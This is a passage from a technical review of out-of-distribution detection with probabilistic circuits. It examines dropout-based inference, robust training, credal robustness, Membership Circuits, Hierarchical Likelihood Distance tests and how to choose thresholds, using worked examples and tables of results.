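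The second way works for any graph but gives only a range for the covariance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two nodes lies between plus and minus the square root of the product of their variances. The third way is to copy each shared node for each path that leads to it, which turns the graph into a tree and makes the covariances zero. According to the talk, there is no need to build the copies in practice, since ignoring the covariance has the same effect.

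Ignoring the covariance between children can understate the uncertainty. Suppose a sum gives equal weight to two children that are the same node, with mean 1 and variance 1/9. With q = 0.9, the full formula gives the sum a variance of 0.140, while the version without covariance gives 0.095, about a third less. The full calculation scales at most quadratically with the size of the circuit, and linearly for trees.

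### What the deviation responds to

The variance on its own is a poor guide to unfamiliarity because it tends to be largest where the likelihood is largest. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes the overall scale. For a single sum node whose children have no variance of their own, write aᵢ for each child's contribution wᵢNᵢ. The relative deviation is then

√(p/q) × √(Σ aᵢ²) / Σ aᵢ.

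The contributions are never negative, so √(Σ aᵢ²) can't exceed Σ aᵢ. With q = 0.9, the relative deviation is therefore at most √(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.333, which it reaches when one child supplies the whole value. It is smallest when all the children contribute equally, and with two children, this minimum is 0.236.

These are the results for the four possible images:

| Image | Likelihood | Mean under dropout | Standard deviation | Relative deviation |
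|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.456 | 0.410 | 0.130 | 0.316 |
| (0,0) | 0.236 | 0.212 | 0.067 | 0.317 |
| (1,0) | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.036 | 0.247 |
| (0,1) | 0.144 | 0.130 | 0.032 | 0.248 |

The two most likely images have the highest relative deviations, because each fits one product well and the other badly. A detector that flagged high relative deviation would flag these two first.

The relative deviation measures how much the circuit relies on a few components, not how far an image is from the data. If an image becomes a billion times less likely under both products, every aᵢ shrinks by the same factor and the relative deviation doesn't change. Out-of-distribution images may well depend on fewer components than in-distribution ones, but that needs testing for each circuit and dataset.

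The deviation also doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Two circuits with identical weights get identical deviations, even if one learned them from ten images and the other from ten million. Since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, TDI's variance is at best a proxy for it. The user chooses the dropout probability, which sets the scale of the variance.

The variation builds up in a deeper circuit. The RAT-SPN for SVHN splits the pixels five times, so each complete combination of leaves passes through 31 sum nodes and contributes only if its edge at every one of them survives. With q = 0.9, this has probability 0.9³¹, or 3.8%. If dropout applies at every sum node, the mean at a class root is therefore 3.8% of its ordinary value. This factor is the same for every image and every class, so ranking images by the mean gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood. The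 relative deviation can now reach 5.0, when a single combination of leaves accounts for the whole likelihood.

### From class likelihoods to class probabilities

The detector uses the class probabilities, so the means and variances of the class roots need one more step. Write A for one class's likelihood times its prior probability and B for the total over all classes. The class probability is A/B. The mean of a ratio has no simple formula, so Ventola and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the ratio by a quadratic around the means:

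E[A/B] ≈ E[A]/E[B] − Cov[A, B]/E[B]² + Var[B] E[A]/E[B]³.

A similar formula gives the variance of the class probability. The paper's appendix also derives a longer expansion that better accounts for B containing A, but this needs further approximations.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes whose roots vary independently and have the same relative variance v, the square of the relative deviation. If the ordinary probability of the first class is a, the formulas reduce to

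mean = a + v a(1 − a)(1 − 2a), standard deviation = √(2v) a(1 − a).

With one sum node per class, v is at most 1/9. At that maximum, a class probability of 0.8 becomes 0.789 with a standard deviation of 0.075, a modest correction towards an even split.

With 31 edges, v can reach 25. A prediction of 99% against 1% then becomes about 75% against 25%, and the entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.57 nats. This could explain how TDI turns slight doubt into high entropy. But the correction can only magnify doubt already there. If the second class starts with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it ends at about 26 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the entropy stays close to zero.

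The approximation also fails in this range. For a class probability of 0.8 and v = 25, the formula gives an impossible mean probability of −1.6. Real class roots share nodes and draw on many components, so their variances may be much smaller than in this extreme case. TDI's areas are within six points of those for Monte Carlo dropout, which does not need the expansion, so the errors do not seem to have done much harm on these datasets.

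It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the inference method. The paper presents TDI as an inference routine that leaves training unchanged, but according to its limitations section, users must consider the dropout probability for training as well as inference. Training with dropout could make the class probabilities less extreme. Testing a circuit trained with dropout but scored with ordinary inference would show how much the dropout training contributes.

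### Rotations and corruptions

Ventola and colleagues also tested familiar content with a changed appearance by training a circuit on MNIST and rotating the test digits in steps of 5° up to 90°. TDI did not change the accuracy, but the entropy began to rise at smaller rotations and reached higher values than without it. The rise is small in absolute terms, since the entropy axis in the talk runs only to about 0.2, while ten equally probable classes would give 2.3 nats.

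Ventola and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to SVHN images, such as frost, blur and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. With TDI, the entropy generally increased with severity, and the predictions were also more accurate than the plain circuit's for Gaussian noise and elastic distortion. Zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression hardly raised the entropy. The circuit still classified nearly all of those images as accurately as before, so Ventola and colleagues regard the low entropy as correct.

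That seems right for a classifier, but these are missed detections if any input from another source counts as out-of-distribution. Predictive entropy, with or without dropout, is a better guide to whether the label can be trusted than to whether the image comes from another source.

### Training a circuit to tolerate changes

Other researchers have tried to make circuits robust by changing the weights themselves. A 2022 method by Peddi, Rahman and Gogate lets an adversary flip up to ε bits in each training example to lower its likelihood, then trains the circuit to assign high likelihood to the altered example.

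This requires the training data. Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PeTeR*, start from a finished circuit and use no data at all. They look for new weights that perform well on the worst distribution within a distance ε of the original circuit's distribution P̂:

max over P, min over Q of E_Q[log P(x)], subject to CW(P̂, Q) ≤ ε.

Here P is the new circuit, Q is an adversary, a circuit with the same graph, and CW is the Circuit-Wasserstein distance. An ordinary Wasserstein distance is the least average change that turns one distribution into another, for example the average number of bits flipped. It is very hard to compute exactly, even between simple distributions, but CW gives an upper bound on it. At two matching sum nodes, CW uses the way of moving weight from the children of one to the children of the other that takes the least total change. At product nodes, it adds the distances between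 matching children. This requires structured decomposability, so that the nodes of the two circuits match up.

PeTeR starts with P and Q both equal to the original circuit and then repeats two steps:

1. Draw samples from Q and adjust P to raise their log-likelihood.
2. Adjust Q to lower the likelihood that P gives to its samples, with a penalty for moving more than ε away from P̂.

Ciotinga and colleagues tested the method on seven binary datasets with 16 to 1,000 variables. The table gives average log-likelihoods in nats for two of them with ε = 5. Each example in the adversarial test set has five flips, chosen one at a time to lower the likelihood under the ordinary maximum-likelihood circuit.

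| Dataset | Method | Original test set | Adversarial flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | Maximum likelihood | −6.09 | −23.02 | −13.24 |
| NLTCS | Perturbed training data | −10.86 | −10.61 | −11.44 |
| NLTCS | PeTeR | −9.90 | −11.75 | −10.76 |
| DNA | Maximum likelihood | −79.97 | −117.82 | −97.00 |
| DNA | Perturbed training data | −85.85 | −98.24 | −92.00 |
| DNA | PeTeR | −84.23 | −96.08 | −91.18 |

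As designed, both robust methods achieve much higher likelihood on corrupted data but lose some likelihood on clean data. On these two datasets, PeTeR loses less likelihood on clean data than the other method.

This makes anomalies harder to catch for a detector that flags low likelihoods. On NLTCS, the ordinary circuit puts the adversarial examples 16.9 nats below the clean ones on average. PeTeR reduces the gap to less than 2 nats. Training on perturbed data makes the adversarial examples slightly more likely than the clean ones. This inversion is deliberate, although it probably helps that the flips were chosen against a different circuit. On DNA, either method reduces the gap from 38 nats to about 12.

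If a few flipped bits are noise the system should tolerate, a smaller gap means fewer needless alarms. If they indicate a faulty sensor, the ordinary circuit is the better detector. *PeTeR* measures only likelihoods, not detection, so it doesn't show how robust training affects the gap for data that differ in content.

### How far the weights can move

A more cautious approach keeps a set of plausible weights instead of a single best estimate, which gives a set of probability distributions called a credal set. A credal classifier returns every class that would be the most probable under at least one of the allowed weightings, so a list of two or more classes indicates uncertainty. Deratani Mauá and colleagues applied this to sum-product networks in 2018 to detect errors on familiar data when training examples are scarce. Ventola and colleagues object that these inference routines require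 a lot of computation and lose the circuit's general tractability.

The calculation is manageable for circuits with a simple enough structure. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, study generative forests, circuits that average decision trees. Each tree's internal nodes are sum nodes with two children, and its leaves treat the class and the features as independent. They define the robustness of a prediction as how large the set of allowed weights can grow before the predicted class could change.

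One of their ways to enlarge the set, called ε-contamination, allows every weight vector of the form (1 − δ)w + δw′, where w holds the trained weights and w′ can be any weights. To test a given δ, they compare the predicted class with each rival by computing the difference between the two classes' likelihoods at every leaf and passing these differences up the tree. At each sum node, they choose the allowed weights that make the result smallest. The prediction is robust if the final difference is positive for every rival. A search then finds the smallest δ at which the prediction is no longer robust.

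The two-pixel circuit illustrates this, with its first product as class A and its second as class B. For the image (1,1), class A scores 0.72 × 0.6 and class B scores 0.06 × 0.4, so A wins. The classes tie only when the weight of A falls from 0.6 to 0.077, which takes a δ of 0.87. For (1,0), the products have values 0.18 and 0.14, and the prediction is much more fragile because a δ of 0.27 is enough for a tie.

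A third pixel with a rare value would lower both classes' likelihoods by the same factor and leave δ unchanged. So this robustness, like predictive entropy, is a property of the prediction and can be high for an input to which the circuit assigns an extremely low likelihood.

Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea on 11 datasets by rejecting the least trustworthy predictions and measuring the accuracy of the rest. The table gives average accuracies for generative forests. The robustness column uses total variation distance, another way to enlarge the set, and the last column uses a measure of epistemic uncertainty obtained by retraining the forest on resampled data.

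| Share of predictions rejected | Robustness | Predictive entropy | Epistemic measure from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.96% | 83.83% | 83.68% |
| 25% | 86.54% | 85.25% | 85.68% |
| 75% | 89.77% | 84.23% | 89.87% |
| 90% | 90.52% | 81.44% | 91.73% |

The entropy column shows overconfidence on familiar data. The 10% of predictions with the lowest entropy are correct less often than the 90% that remain after rejecting those with the highest entropy. Both measures that account for parameter uncertainty avoid this, which supports the general diagnosis of Ventola and colleagues. Robustness does nearly as well as the retraining measure and needs only one trained forest. But the experiment tests only how well the measures identify familiar inputs that the forest misclassifies, because it includes no foreign data.

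## Tests built from a circuit's inner nodes

The likelihood threshold rule and dropout inference both take their score from the top node of a circuit. Every other node also computes a likelihood, for the part of the input in its scope. Two methods from 2026 use these inner likelihoods: Membership Circuits, which test one input at a time, and the Hierarchical Likelihood Distance, which tests batches.

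### How an odd part can cancel out

Consider again the circuit that makes each of 1,000 pixels white with probability 0.1. An image with 100 white pixels followed by 900 black ones has exactly the average log-likelihood. Suppose we add two product nodes, one over the first 100 pixels and one over the other 900, and let the root multiply them. The distribution stays the same, but there are now two more values to check:

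| Node | Log-likelihood of the image | Average over samples | Standard deviations from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 pixels | −230.3 | −32.5 | −30 |
| Other 900 pixels | −94.8 | −292.6 | +10 |
| Root | −325.1 | −325.1 | 0 |

The first block is 198 nats less likely than usual and the rest is 198 nats more likely, so the deviations cancel at the root. The extra nodes help only because they separate the first block from the rest. If one node covered the odd-numbered pixels and the other the even-numbered ones, each would have 50 white pixels out of 500, which is exactly average.

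A low value at an inner node is not enough on its own to flag an input. In the two-pixel circuit, the X1 leaf under the first product gives a white pixel probability 0.9, while the circuit as a whole gives it 0.62. An ordinary image that fits the second product can therefore get low values at the leaves of the first. A detector has to allow for this, either in how it combines the nodes' values or by comparing them with the values ID inputs usually produce.

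### Combining p-values from the leaves up

*Membership Circuits*, a 2026 paper by Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues for a hypothesis-testing workshop at ICML, uses p-values to test whether an input belongs to the familiar distribution. A p-value is the probability that an input from that distribution would look at least as extreme as the one observed. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on inputs from the distribution. According to Bhumika K and colleagues, a Membership Circuit combines p-values at the nodes of a trained circuit, from the bottom up, into a single value at the root. Wittelsbach and colleagues describe the calculation as exact and efficient, and say it provides formal guarantees on the hypothesis that the input belongs to the distribution.

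With many variables, "extreme" has no obvious meaning. If it means "unlikely", thresholding a p-value computed from the root likelihood is equivalent to thresholding the likelihood itself. The all-black image would get a p-value of 1, the least suspicious value possible.

Exact cumulative probabilities don't solve the problem either. In *Probabilistic Circuits for Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Broadrick, Cao and colleagues (2024) show how to get them from a smooth, decomposable circuit over continuous variables. Replacing each leaf's density with its cumulative distribution function makes the root compute the probability that every variable is at or below its observed value. With one variable, this probability is below 0.05 for 5% of inputs drawn from the circuit's distribution. With independent variables, that share rises to 20% for two variables and 99.9% for ten.

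Product nodes are easier to handle because their children are independent. Fisher's method combines two independent p-values whose product is c into a single p-value, c(1 − log c). In the 1,000-pixel example, the first block has a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the rest has a p-value of 1, so the combined p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁸, whereas a p-value based on the root likelihood would be about 0.5.

At sum nodes, averaging the children's p-values can break the guarantee. Suppose a sum node gives equal weight to two components that lie far apart. An input from one component has a p-value near zero under the other, so the average is about half the input's p-value under its own component. A cutoff of 0.05 on the average would therefore flag about 10% of familiar inputs.

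Even with a valid way of combining the nodes, the circuit's guarantee covers only inputs drawn from its own distribution. If the circuit fits the data badly, real ID inputs may get small p-values far too often. Wittelsbach and colleagues report that Membership Circuits show when the learned architecture has failed to capture the dataset. They also study how well the test detects OOD inputs.

If the model is right, the p-values of held-out ID inputs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they can be used to check the fit. Kurscheidt and Vergari apply this check to normalizing flows in *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing*. They compute the p-values from statistics of the flow's codes and recalibrate the test statistic before using it on single inputs.

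### A vector of node likelihoods

Bhumika K and colleagues keep the node values separate instead of merging them into one number. They select m nodes before seeing the test batch and collect their likelihoods in a Hierarchical Likelihood Vector:

L(x) = (p₁(x), p₂(x), …, pₘ(x)).

Each entry depends only on the variables in its node's scope, and one pass through the circuit computes them all. Write μ_P for the average vector over inputs from the circuit's distribution P, and μ_Q for the average over inputs from another distribution Q. The Hierarchical Likelihood Distance (HLD) is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two averages:

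d(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

Since Q is unknown in practice, the test replaces μ_Q with the average vector over the T inputs in the batch.

Suppose a broken camera sends ten black images to the two-pixel circuit. With the four leaves and the root as the selected nodes, the vectors are:

| Node | Average over the black images | Average under the circuit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 leaf, first product | 0.100 | 0.596 | −0.496 |
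| X2 leaf, first product | 0.200 | 0.560 | −0.360 |
| X1 leaf, second product | 0.800 | 0.428 | +0.372 |
| X2 leaf, second product | 0.700 | 0.460 | +0.240 |
| Root | 0.236 | 0.311 | −0.075 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.76. The circuit would produce ten black images in a row about once in two million batches. But the batch's average log-likelihood is −1.44, which for ten images is only 1.1 standard deviations below the normal average of −1.27, so a test based on the root log-likelihood would accept the batch.

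### A cutoff from the circuit alone

Even a batch from P has a distance above zero, because its average vector varies by chance. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the vector under P, and let tr stand for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared distance then has mean tr(Σ)/T and variance of about 2 tr(Σ²)/T². Treating it as normally distributed gives the cutoff

τ = √( tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ²)) ),

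where z is 1.645 for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. In the two-pixel example, tr(Σ) is 0.379 and tr(Σ²) is 0.084, so the cutoff is about 1.03/√T. For ten images it is 0.32, and the test flags the black batch.

The formula needs no held-out data, because the circuit can supply μ_P and Σ exactly. The average value of a node n with scope S is

Σ p_S(x_S) pₙ(x_S),

where the sum runs over every setting of the variables in S, and p_S is the whole circuit's marginal distribution over them. For the X1 leaf under the first product, this is 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.596. For larger scopes, structured decomposability makes it possible to build the product of the marginal and the node's own distribution as a new circuit, which gives the total in one pass.

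The covariance of two nodes also requires the average of their product, and therefore a product of three circuits. Bhumika K and colleagues prove that any two scopes in a smooth, structured-decomposable circuit are equal, nested or disjoint. This rules out partly overlapping scopes, such as {1,2,3} and {3,4}, which would make the calculation difficult.

For a circuit with N nodes and a vector of m entries, the covariance calculation takes on the order of m²N³ steps in the worst case. The paper's largest circuit for tabular data has 445 nodes and a vector of 305 entries, so the calculation would take about 8 trillion steps, but it runs only once, after training. Exact values are convenient, but estimates from samples would be simpler to compute and probably accurate enough for the test. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so averages over 10,000 samples from the circuit have a standard error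 of at most 0.005.

The normal approximation is a larger source of error. It works best when many independent sources of variation contribute to the distance. If one dominates, the squared distance is far from normal, and the cutoff for a 5% target has a true false-alarm rate of 6.8%. In the experiments on tabular data, batches sampled from the circuit itself had false-alarm rates between 5.9% and 6.7%. With a target of 1%, the rate was about 3%. Computing the exact cutoff numerically from Σ would avoid most of this error for larger batches.

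### Results on tables and digits

The main experiments use five tabular datasets. Adult and Census-KDD contain census records, divided by income. Covertype describes plots of forest, Connect-4 contains board positions that lead to a win, loss or draw, and Sensorless contains measurements from an electric drive that is either healthy or has one of several faults. In each test pair, one class serves as ID and another as OOD. Ten of the 21 pairs come from Sensorless, so that dataset strongly influences the averages.

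For each pair, Bhumika K and colleagues train a circuit on half of the ID class and use the other half to measure false alarms. The circuits are hidden Chow–Liu trees, which link strongly dependent variables in a tree and give each variable a hidden state, here with four possible values. The researchers draw 500 batches of each size and use the same 5% target for every method.

The baselines are root likelihood, the typicality test, TDI and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard test that compares two samples by measuring how similar their rows are. The root-likelihood baseline compares the average log-likelihood of the test batch with that of a reference batch from the circuit and flags large differences in either direction, so it differs from the one-line threshold rule.

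| Method | Detection rate, T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | False-alarm rate on real ID data, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLD | 0.040 | 0.716 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.178 |
| MMD | 0.028 | 0.681 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.807 |
| Root likelihood | 0.090 | 0.276 | 0.542 | 0.774 | 0.446 |
| Typicality | 0.119 | 0.352 | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.753 |
| TDI | 0.089 | 0.275 | 0.544 | 0.785 | 0.428 |

HLD detects far more OOD batches of ten than root likelihood does. Part of this lead could come from noise in root likelihood's reference batch, which is only as large as the test batch, whereas HLD uses an exact average. Removing that noise would help about as much as doubling the batch size. But root likelihood detects only 46% of OOD batches even at a batch size of 50, so the noise can't explain its deficit at ten. The noise could explain HLD's much smaller lead over MMD, which also uses a reference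 batch the size of the test batch.

TDI's detection rates are almost the same as root likelihood's. If TDI's score mostly follows the likelihood, as the raw dropout variance tends to, it would add little information to this test.

No method is useful on single rows. HLD detects 4.0% of them, no better than flagging 5% at random. The 1,000-pixel circuit shows why a test on a vector of node likelihoods can need a batch. Suppose the vector contains only the leaf likelihoods. For a single image, the squared distance depends only on the number of white pixels. The image that starts with 100 white pixels has a squared distance of 57.6, which is exactly the average for samples and below the squared cutoff of 61.8. With two copies of this image, the squared distance is still 57.6, but the squared cutoff falls to 30.9, so the test flags them.

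The researchers also tested all 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits, with the images reduced to 7×7 black-or-white pixels. For single images, the detection rate was 0.624 for typicality, 0.500 for TDI, 0.498 for root likelihood and 0.419 for HLD. HLD also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 9.9% on held-out digits. With ten images, HLD's detection rate rose to 0.997, compared with 0.944 for typicality and 0.905 for root likelihood.

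### How much the inner nodes contribute

Bhumika K and colleagues explain these results by the hierarchy of inner nodes, but their own comparison of node types suggests that the leaves do most of the work. They recommend combining leaves and sum nodes, which beats every other combination they summarise. That summary leaves out vectors with only one type of node. Averaging the detection rates they give for each dataset fills the gap:

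| Nodes in the vector | T = 10 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves only | 0.577 | 0.935 | 0.979 |
| Sums only | 0.176 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Products only | 0.061 | 0.373 | 0.600 |
| Leaves and sums | 0.369 | 0.844 | 0.918 |
| All three | 0.177 | 0.622 | 0.807 |

Leaves alone do best at all three batch sizes. Each leaf in these circuits describes a single column, so a test that uses only leaves compares how often each value occurs in each column, not how the columns depend on one another. A simple test of column frequencies might therefore do about as well and would have been a useful baseline.

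Sum nodes help in some cases. On Adult, adding them to the leaves raises the detection rate for batches of ten from 89.1% to 96.8%. On Connect-4, a test using only sum nodes detects 97% of batches of 100, compared with 90% for one using only leaves. On Sensorless, though, a test using only leaves detects 97% of batches of ten, and adding the sum nodes reduces this to 12%.

The cutoff formula may explain the drop. Every extra node adds its variance to tr(Σ), which raises the cutoff even if OOD data barely shift the node's average. Suppose a node has a likelihood of 0.5 for one ID input in a hundred and almost zero for the others. Its average is 0.005 and its standard deviation is 0.05. If OOD inputs never match the node, its average falls to zero, a shift of 0.005. On its own, this node could not trigger an alarm until the batch had about 330 inputs.

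Using likelihoods instead of log-likelihoods also gives nodes with large scopes little influence. In the 1,000-pixel circuit, the root's value never exceeds 10⁻⁴⁵, so including it in the vector has no measurable effect. The odd image stands out clearly on a logarithmic scale at the node over the first 100 pixels, but even that node's likelihood never exceeds 0.00003.

There is also reason for some caution about the main result of 0.716 for batches of ten. Bhumika K and colleagues say their main experiments use leaves and sums, but that combination averages only 0.369 in their comparison of node types. For Sensorless, the main result is 0.978, close to the 0.968 for leaves alone and far from the 0.122 for leaves and sums. On Adult, a separate experiment on circuit size gives 0.104 for batches of ten, while the node comparison gives 0.968 with the same kind of circuit and the same number of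 hidden states. The paper doesn't explain these differences. The results for batches of 100 or more are more consistent, except on Sensorless.

The separate entries can also locate a shift, because the nodes with the largest differences indicate which variables changed. For a circuit trained on zeros and tested on eights, these nodes covered the centre of the image, where an eight has a stroke and a zero doesn't. When it was tested on sixes, they covered the centre and upper right. Because the nodes' scopes overlap, Bhumika K and colleagues treat these regions as clues, not causal explanations.

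### False alarms from an imperfect circuit

The 5% target applies to batches drawn from the circuit's distribution, which never matches real data perfectly. As the batch grows, the cutoff shrinks towards zero, while the distance between the real ID data and the circuit stays the same. Suppose the first pixel is white in 67% of real images, but the two-pixel circuit gives this a probability of 62%. The distance between their average vectors is about 0.05, and the cutoff of 1.03/√T falls below this at about 400 images. The test would then flag most larger batches of ordinary images as OOD.

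This happens to every method in the experiments. HLD's false-alarm rate on held-out tabular data rises from 6.5% for batches of ten to 17.8% for batches of 1,000, and the other methods' rates reach between 43% and 81%. A stricter target only delays the problem. For HLD with batches of 2,500, lowering the target from 10% to 1% reduces the actual false-alarm rate from 62% to 39%.

These alarms are statistically correct, because the test checks whether the batch comes from the circuit's distribution, and the batch doesn't. But an operator who wants to know whether the data have changed since training would count them as false.

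This badly distorted the root-based scores on Connect-4. With batches of 1,000, typicality flagged every held-out ID batch but only a third of the OOD batches, and root likelihood flagged 76% of the ID batches and 34% of the OOD ones. The average log-likelihood of real ID positions evidently differed from the circuit's own average, while some OOD positions happened to have an average close to it. HLD flagged every OOD batch, but also 25% of the ID ones.

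HLD's false-alarm rates may be lower partly because it relies mainly on leaves, and so checks the column frequencies more than the dependencies between columns. Training fits the frequencies best. A full EM update makes the column frequencies of a hidden Chow–Liu tree equal to those of the training data, even if the circuit's dependencies between columns are wrong. In the two-pixel circuit, for example, the EM update sets P(X1=1) to exactly 0.75, its frequency in the four training images.

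Even then, a small training set adds some error because its column frequencies differ by chance from those of later data. Among the four tabular datasets with separate results, HLD's false-alarm rate at 1,000 inputs was highest on Sensorless (35%), where the circuit was trained on 2,659 rows, and lowest on Covertype (7.7%), where the circuits were trained on at least 17,877 rows.

HLD's false-alarm rate for batches of 1,000 rose from 17.8% on 7×7 MNIST images to 82.3% on full-size ones, where the other methods' rates were between 86% and 99.5%. Bhumika K and colleagues attribute the high rates to the circuits, whose generated digits look fragmented and noisy. Batches of ten gave HLD a much better trade-off, with a detection rate of 99.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. With batches of 200, its false-alarm rate was already 35%, slightly above the 31% for typicality.

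### Shifts that the distance misses

HLD can be zero for two different distributions, which is why Bhumika K and colleagues call it a pseudo-metric. They prove that it equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of a weighted sum of the selected node likelihoods, over all weights whose squares add up to at most one. HLD therefore cannot detect a change that affects none of those averages, however large the batch. They also show that HLD is at most √(m/2 · KL(P ‖ Q)), so it is small whenever the KL divergence is small, but the converse need not hold.

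For example, suppose a fault makes the two pixels independent without changing how often each one is white. If the vector contains only the leaves, the distance is zero. Adding the root raises it to 0.032, which exceeds the cutoff only for batches of more than about 1,000 images. In larger problems, far more such changes are possible. A Connect-4 board has 42 squares with three possible states each, or about 10²⁰ combinations, while the vector of leaves and sums contains only 305 averages.

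In all of these experiments, OOD batches contained only OOD inputs. If only one input in ten is OOD, the distance shrinks to a tenth. The cutoff is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so detecting the same kind of shift takes a batch about 100 times as large. With batches that large, an imperfect circuit may cause frequent false alarms.

The method also requires discrete data, because its statistical analysis relies on every entry lying between 0 and 1. Densities have no upper limit, so a single very narrow leaf could dominate the distance. Bhumika K and colleagues therefore binned continuous columns and converted MNIST to black and white. The test could in principle also run on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since colour images with 256 brightness levels are discrete, but the experiments don't include them.

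## Choosing the threshold

The last premise of the likelihood threshold rule is that a single cutoff separates ID inputs from OOD ones. Their scores usually overlap, so almost any cutoff rejects some ID inputs and accepts some OOD ones, and the operator can only choose the balance between these two errors.

Suppose log-likelihoods follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 40, and the mean is −300 for ID inputs and −400 for OOD inputs. A cutoff of −366 flags 5% of the ID inputs and 80% of the OOD ones. Raising the cutoff to −334 flags 95% of the OOD inputs, but also 20% of the ID ones.

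Moving the cutoff can't fix a score that ranks inputs wrongly. Suppose OOD inputs score higher on average than ID inputs, with a mean of −200. A cutoff of −366 then flags only about one OOD input in 60,000. Raising the cutoff at first rejects ID inputs faster than OOD inputs, because the ID inputs have the lowest scores. Catching half of the OOD inputs requires a cutoff of −200, which also discards 99.4% of the ID inputs.

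### What AUROC hides

AUROC summarises performance over all cutoffs, including many that no operator would use. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) shows how much AUROC can hide, using tests of two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN scores an image by the classifier's highest class probability, after some adjustments, and SNGP adds an approximate Gaussian process to the network. Neither method's score is a likelihood, but the problem is the same for any score. TinyImageNet is a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs.

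| Detector | OOD data | AUROC | OOD images missed at 5% false alarms | OOD images missed with a cutoff tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | SVHN | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 0.974 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | LSUN | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.90, ODIN misses half of the house numbers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the same cutoff, it misses only 4% of the TinyImageNet images.

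Many papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the first example above it is 20%. The usual abbreviation, FPR@95, has two meanings because papers differ on which class is "positive". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) counts OOD as positive, so its FPR@95 is this false-alarm rate. If ID is positive, FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs.

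The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different values. If the OOD log-likelihoods in the first example had a standard deviation of 80 instead of 40, the AUROC would be 0.87, and FPR@95 would be 79% under one definition and 33% under the other.

Fixing the detection rate also requires using the OOD test set to choose the cutoff, and choosing it again for every new OOD dataset. A deployed detector has to use one cutoff for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting a single cutoff from ID data or separate validation outliers and using it for all the test sets.

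They also propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve, which averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. For scores in that range, it equals (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score) / 2, so it depends only on the two means and improves as the gap between them widens. The measure is a doubtful guide to errors at any particular cutoff. On TinyImageNet, SNGP scores better than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34, where lower is better), although it misses three times as many images at 5% false alarms.

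### How many alarms are correct

Precision usually means the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common OOD inputs are. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* uses "OOD precision" to mean the detection rate, which does not depend on how common they are.

If a share π of all inputs are OOD, the detection rate is D and the false-alarm rate is F, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

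Take the plain circuit from the SVHN experiment, which detected 24% of LSUN images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and give it 10,000 inputs:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 495 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 240 | 450 | 35% |
| 50% | 1,200 | 250 | 83% |

The circuit and the cutoff are the same in every row. Benchmarks often use equal numbers of ID and OOD images, as in the last row, so precision measured on a benchmark can be much higher than precision in a system that rarely receives OOD inputs.

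When 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector also lowers their share only slightly, to 0.8% of the inputs it accepts (76 of 9,481). Better detection alone would not make the alarms reliable either. Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs would have a precision of only 17% at a 5% false-alarm rate. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

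The best cutoff depends on how common OOD inputs are and on what each error costs. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a missed OOD input. With cutoff t, the expected cost per input is

C(t) = (1 − π) a F(t) + π b (1 − D(t)).

Raising t slightly adds false alarms at a rate f(t), the density of ID scores at t, and detections at a rate g(t), the density of OOD scores there. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

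f(t) / g(t) = πb / ((1 − π)a).

In the first example f(t)/g(t) equals e^((t + 350)/16), which gives t = −350 + 16 log(πb/((1 − π)a)). The best cutoff varies widely:

| Share OOD | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best cutoff | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | −424 | 0.1% | 28% |
| 1% | 20 | −376 | 2.9% | 73% |
| 10% | 1 | −385 | 1.7% | 64% |
| 10% | 20 | −337 | 17.6% | 94% |

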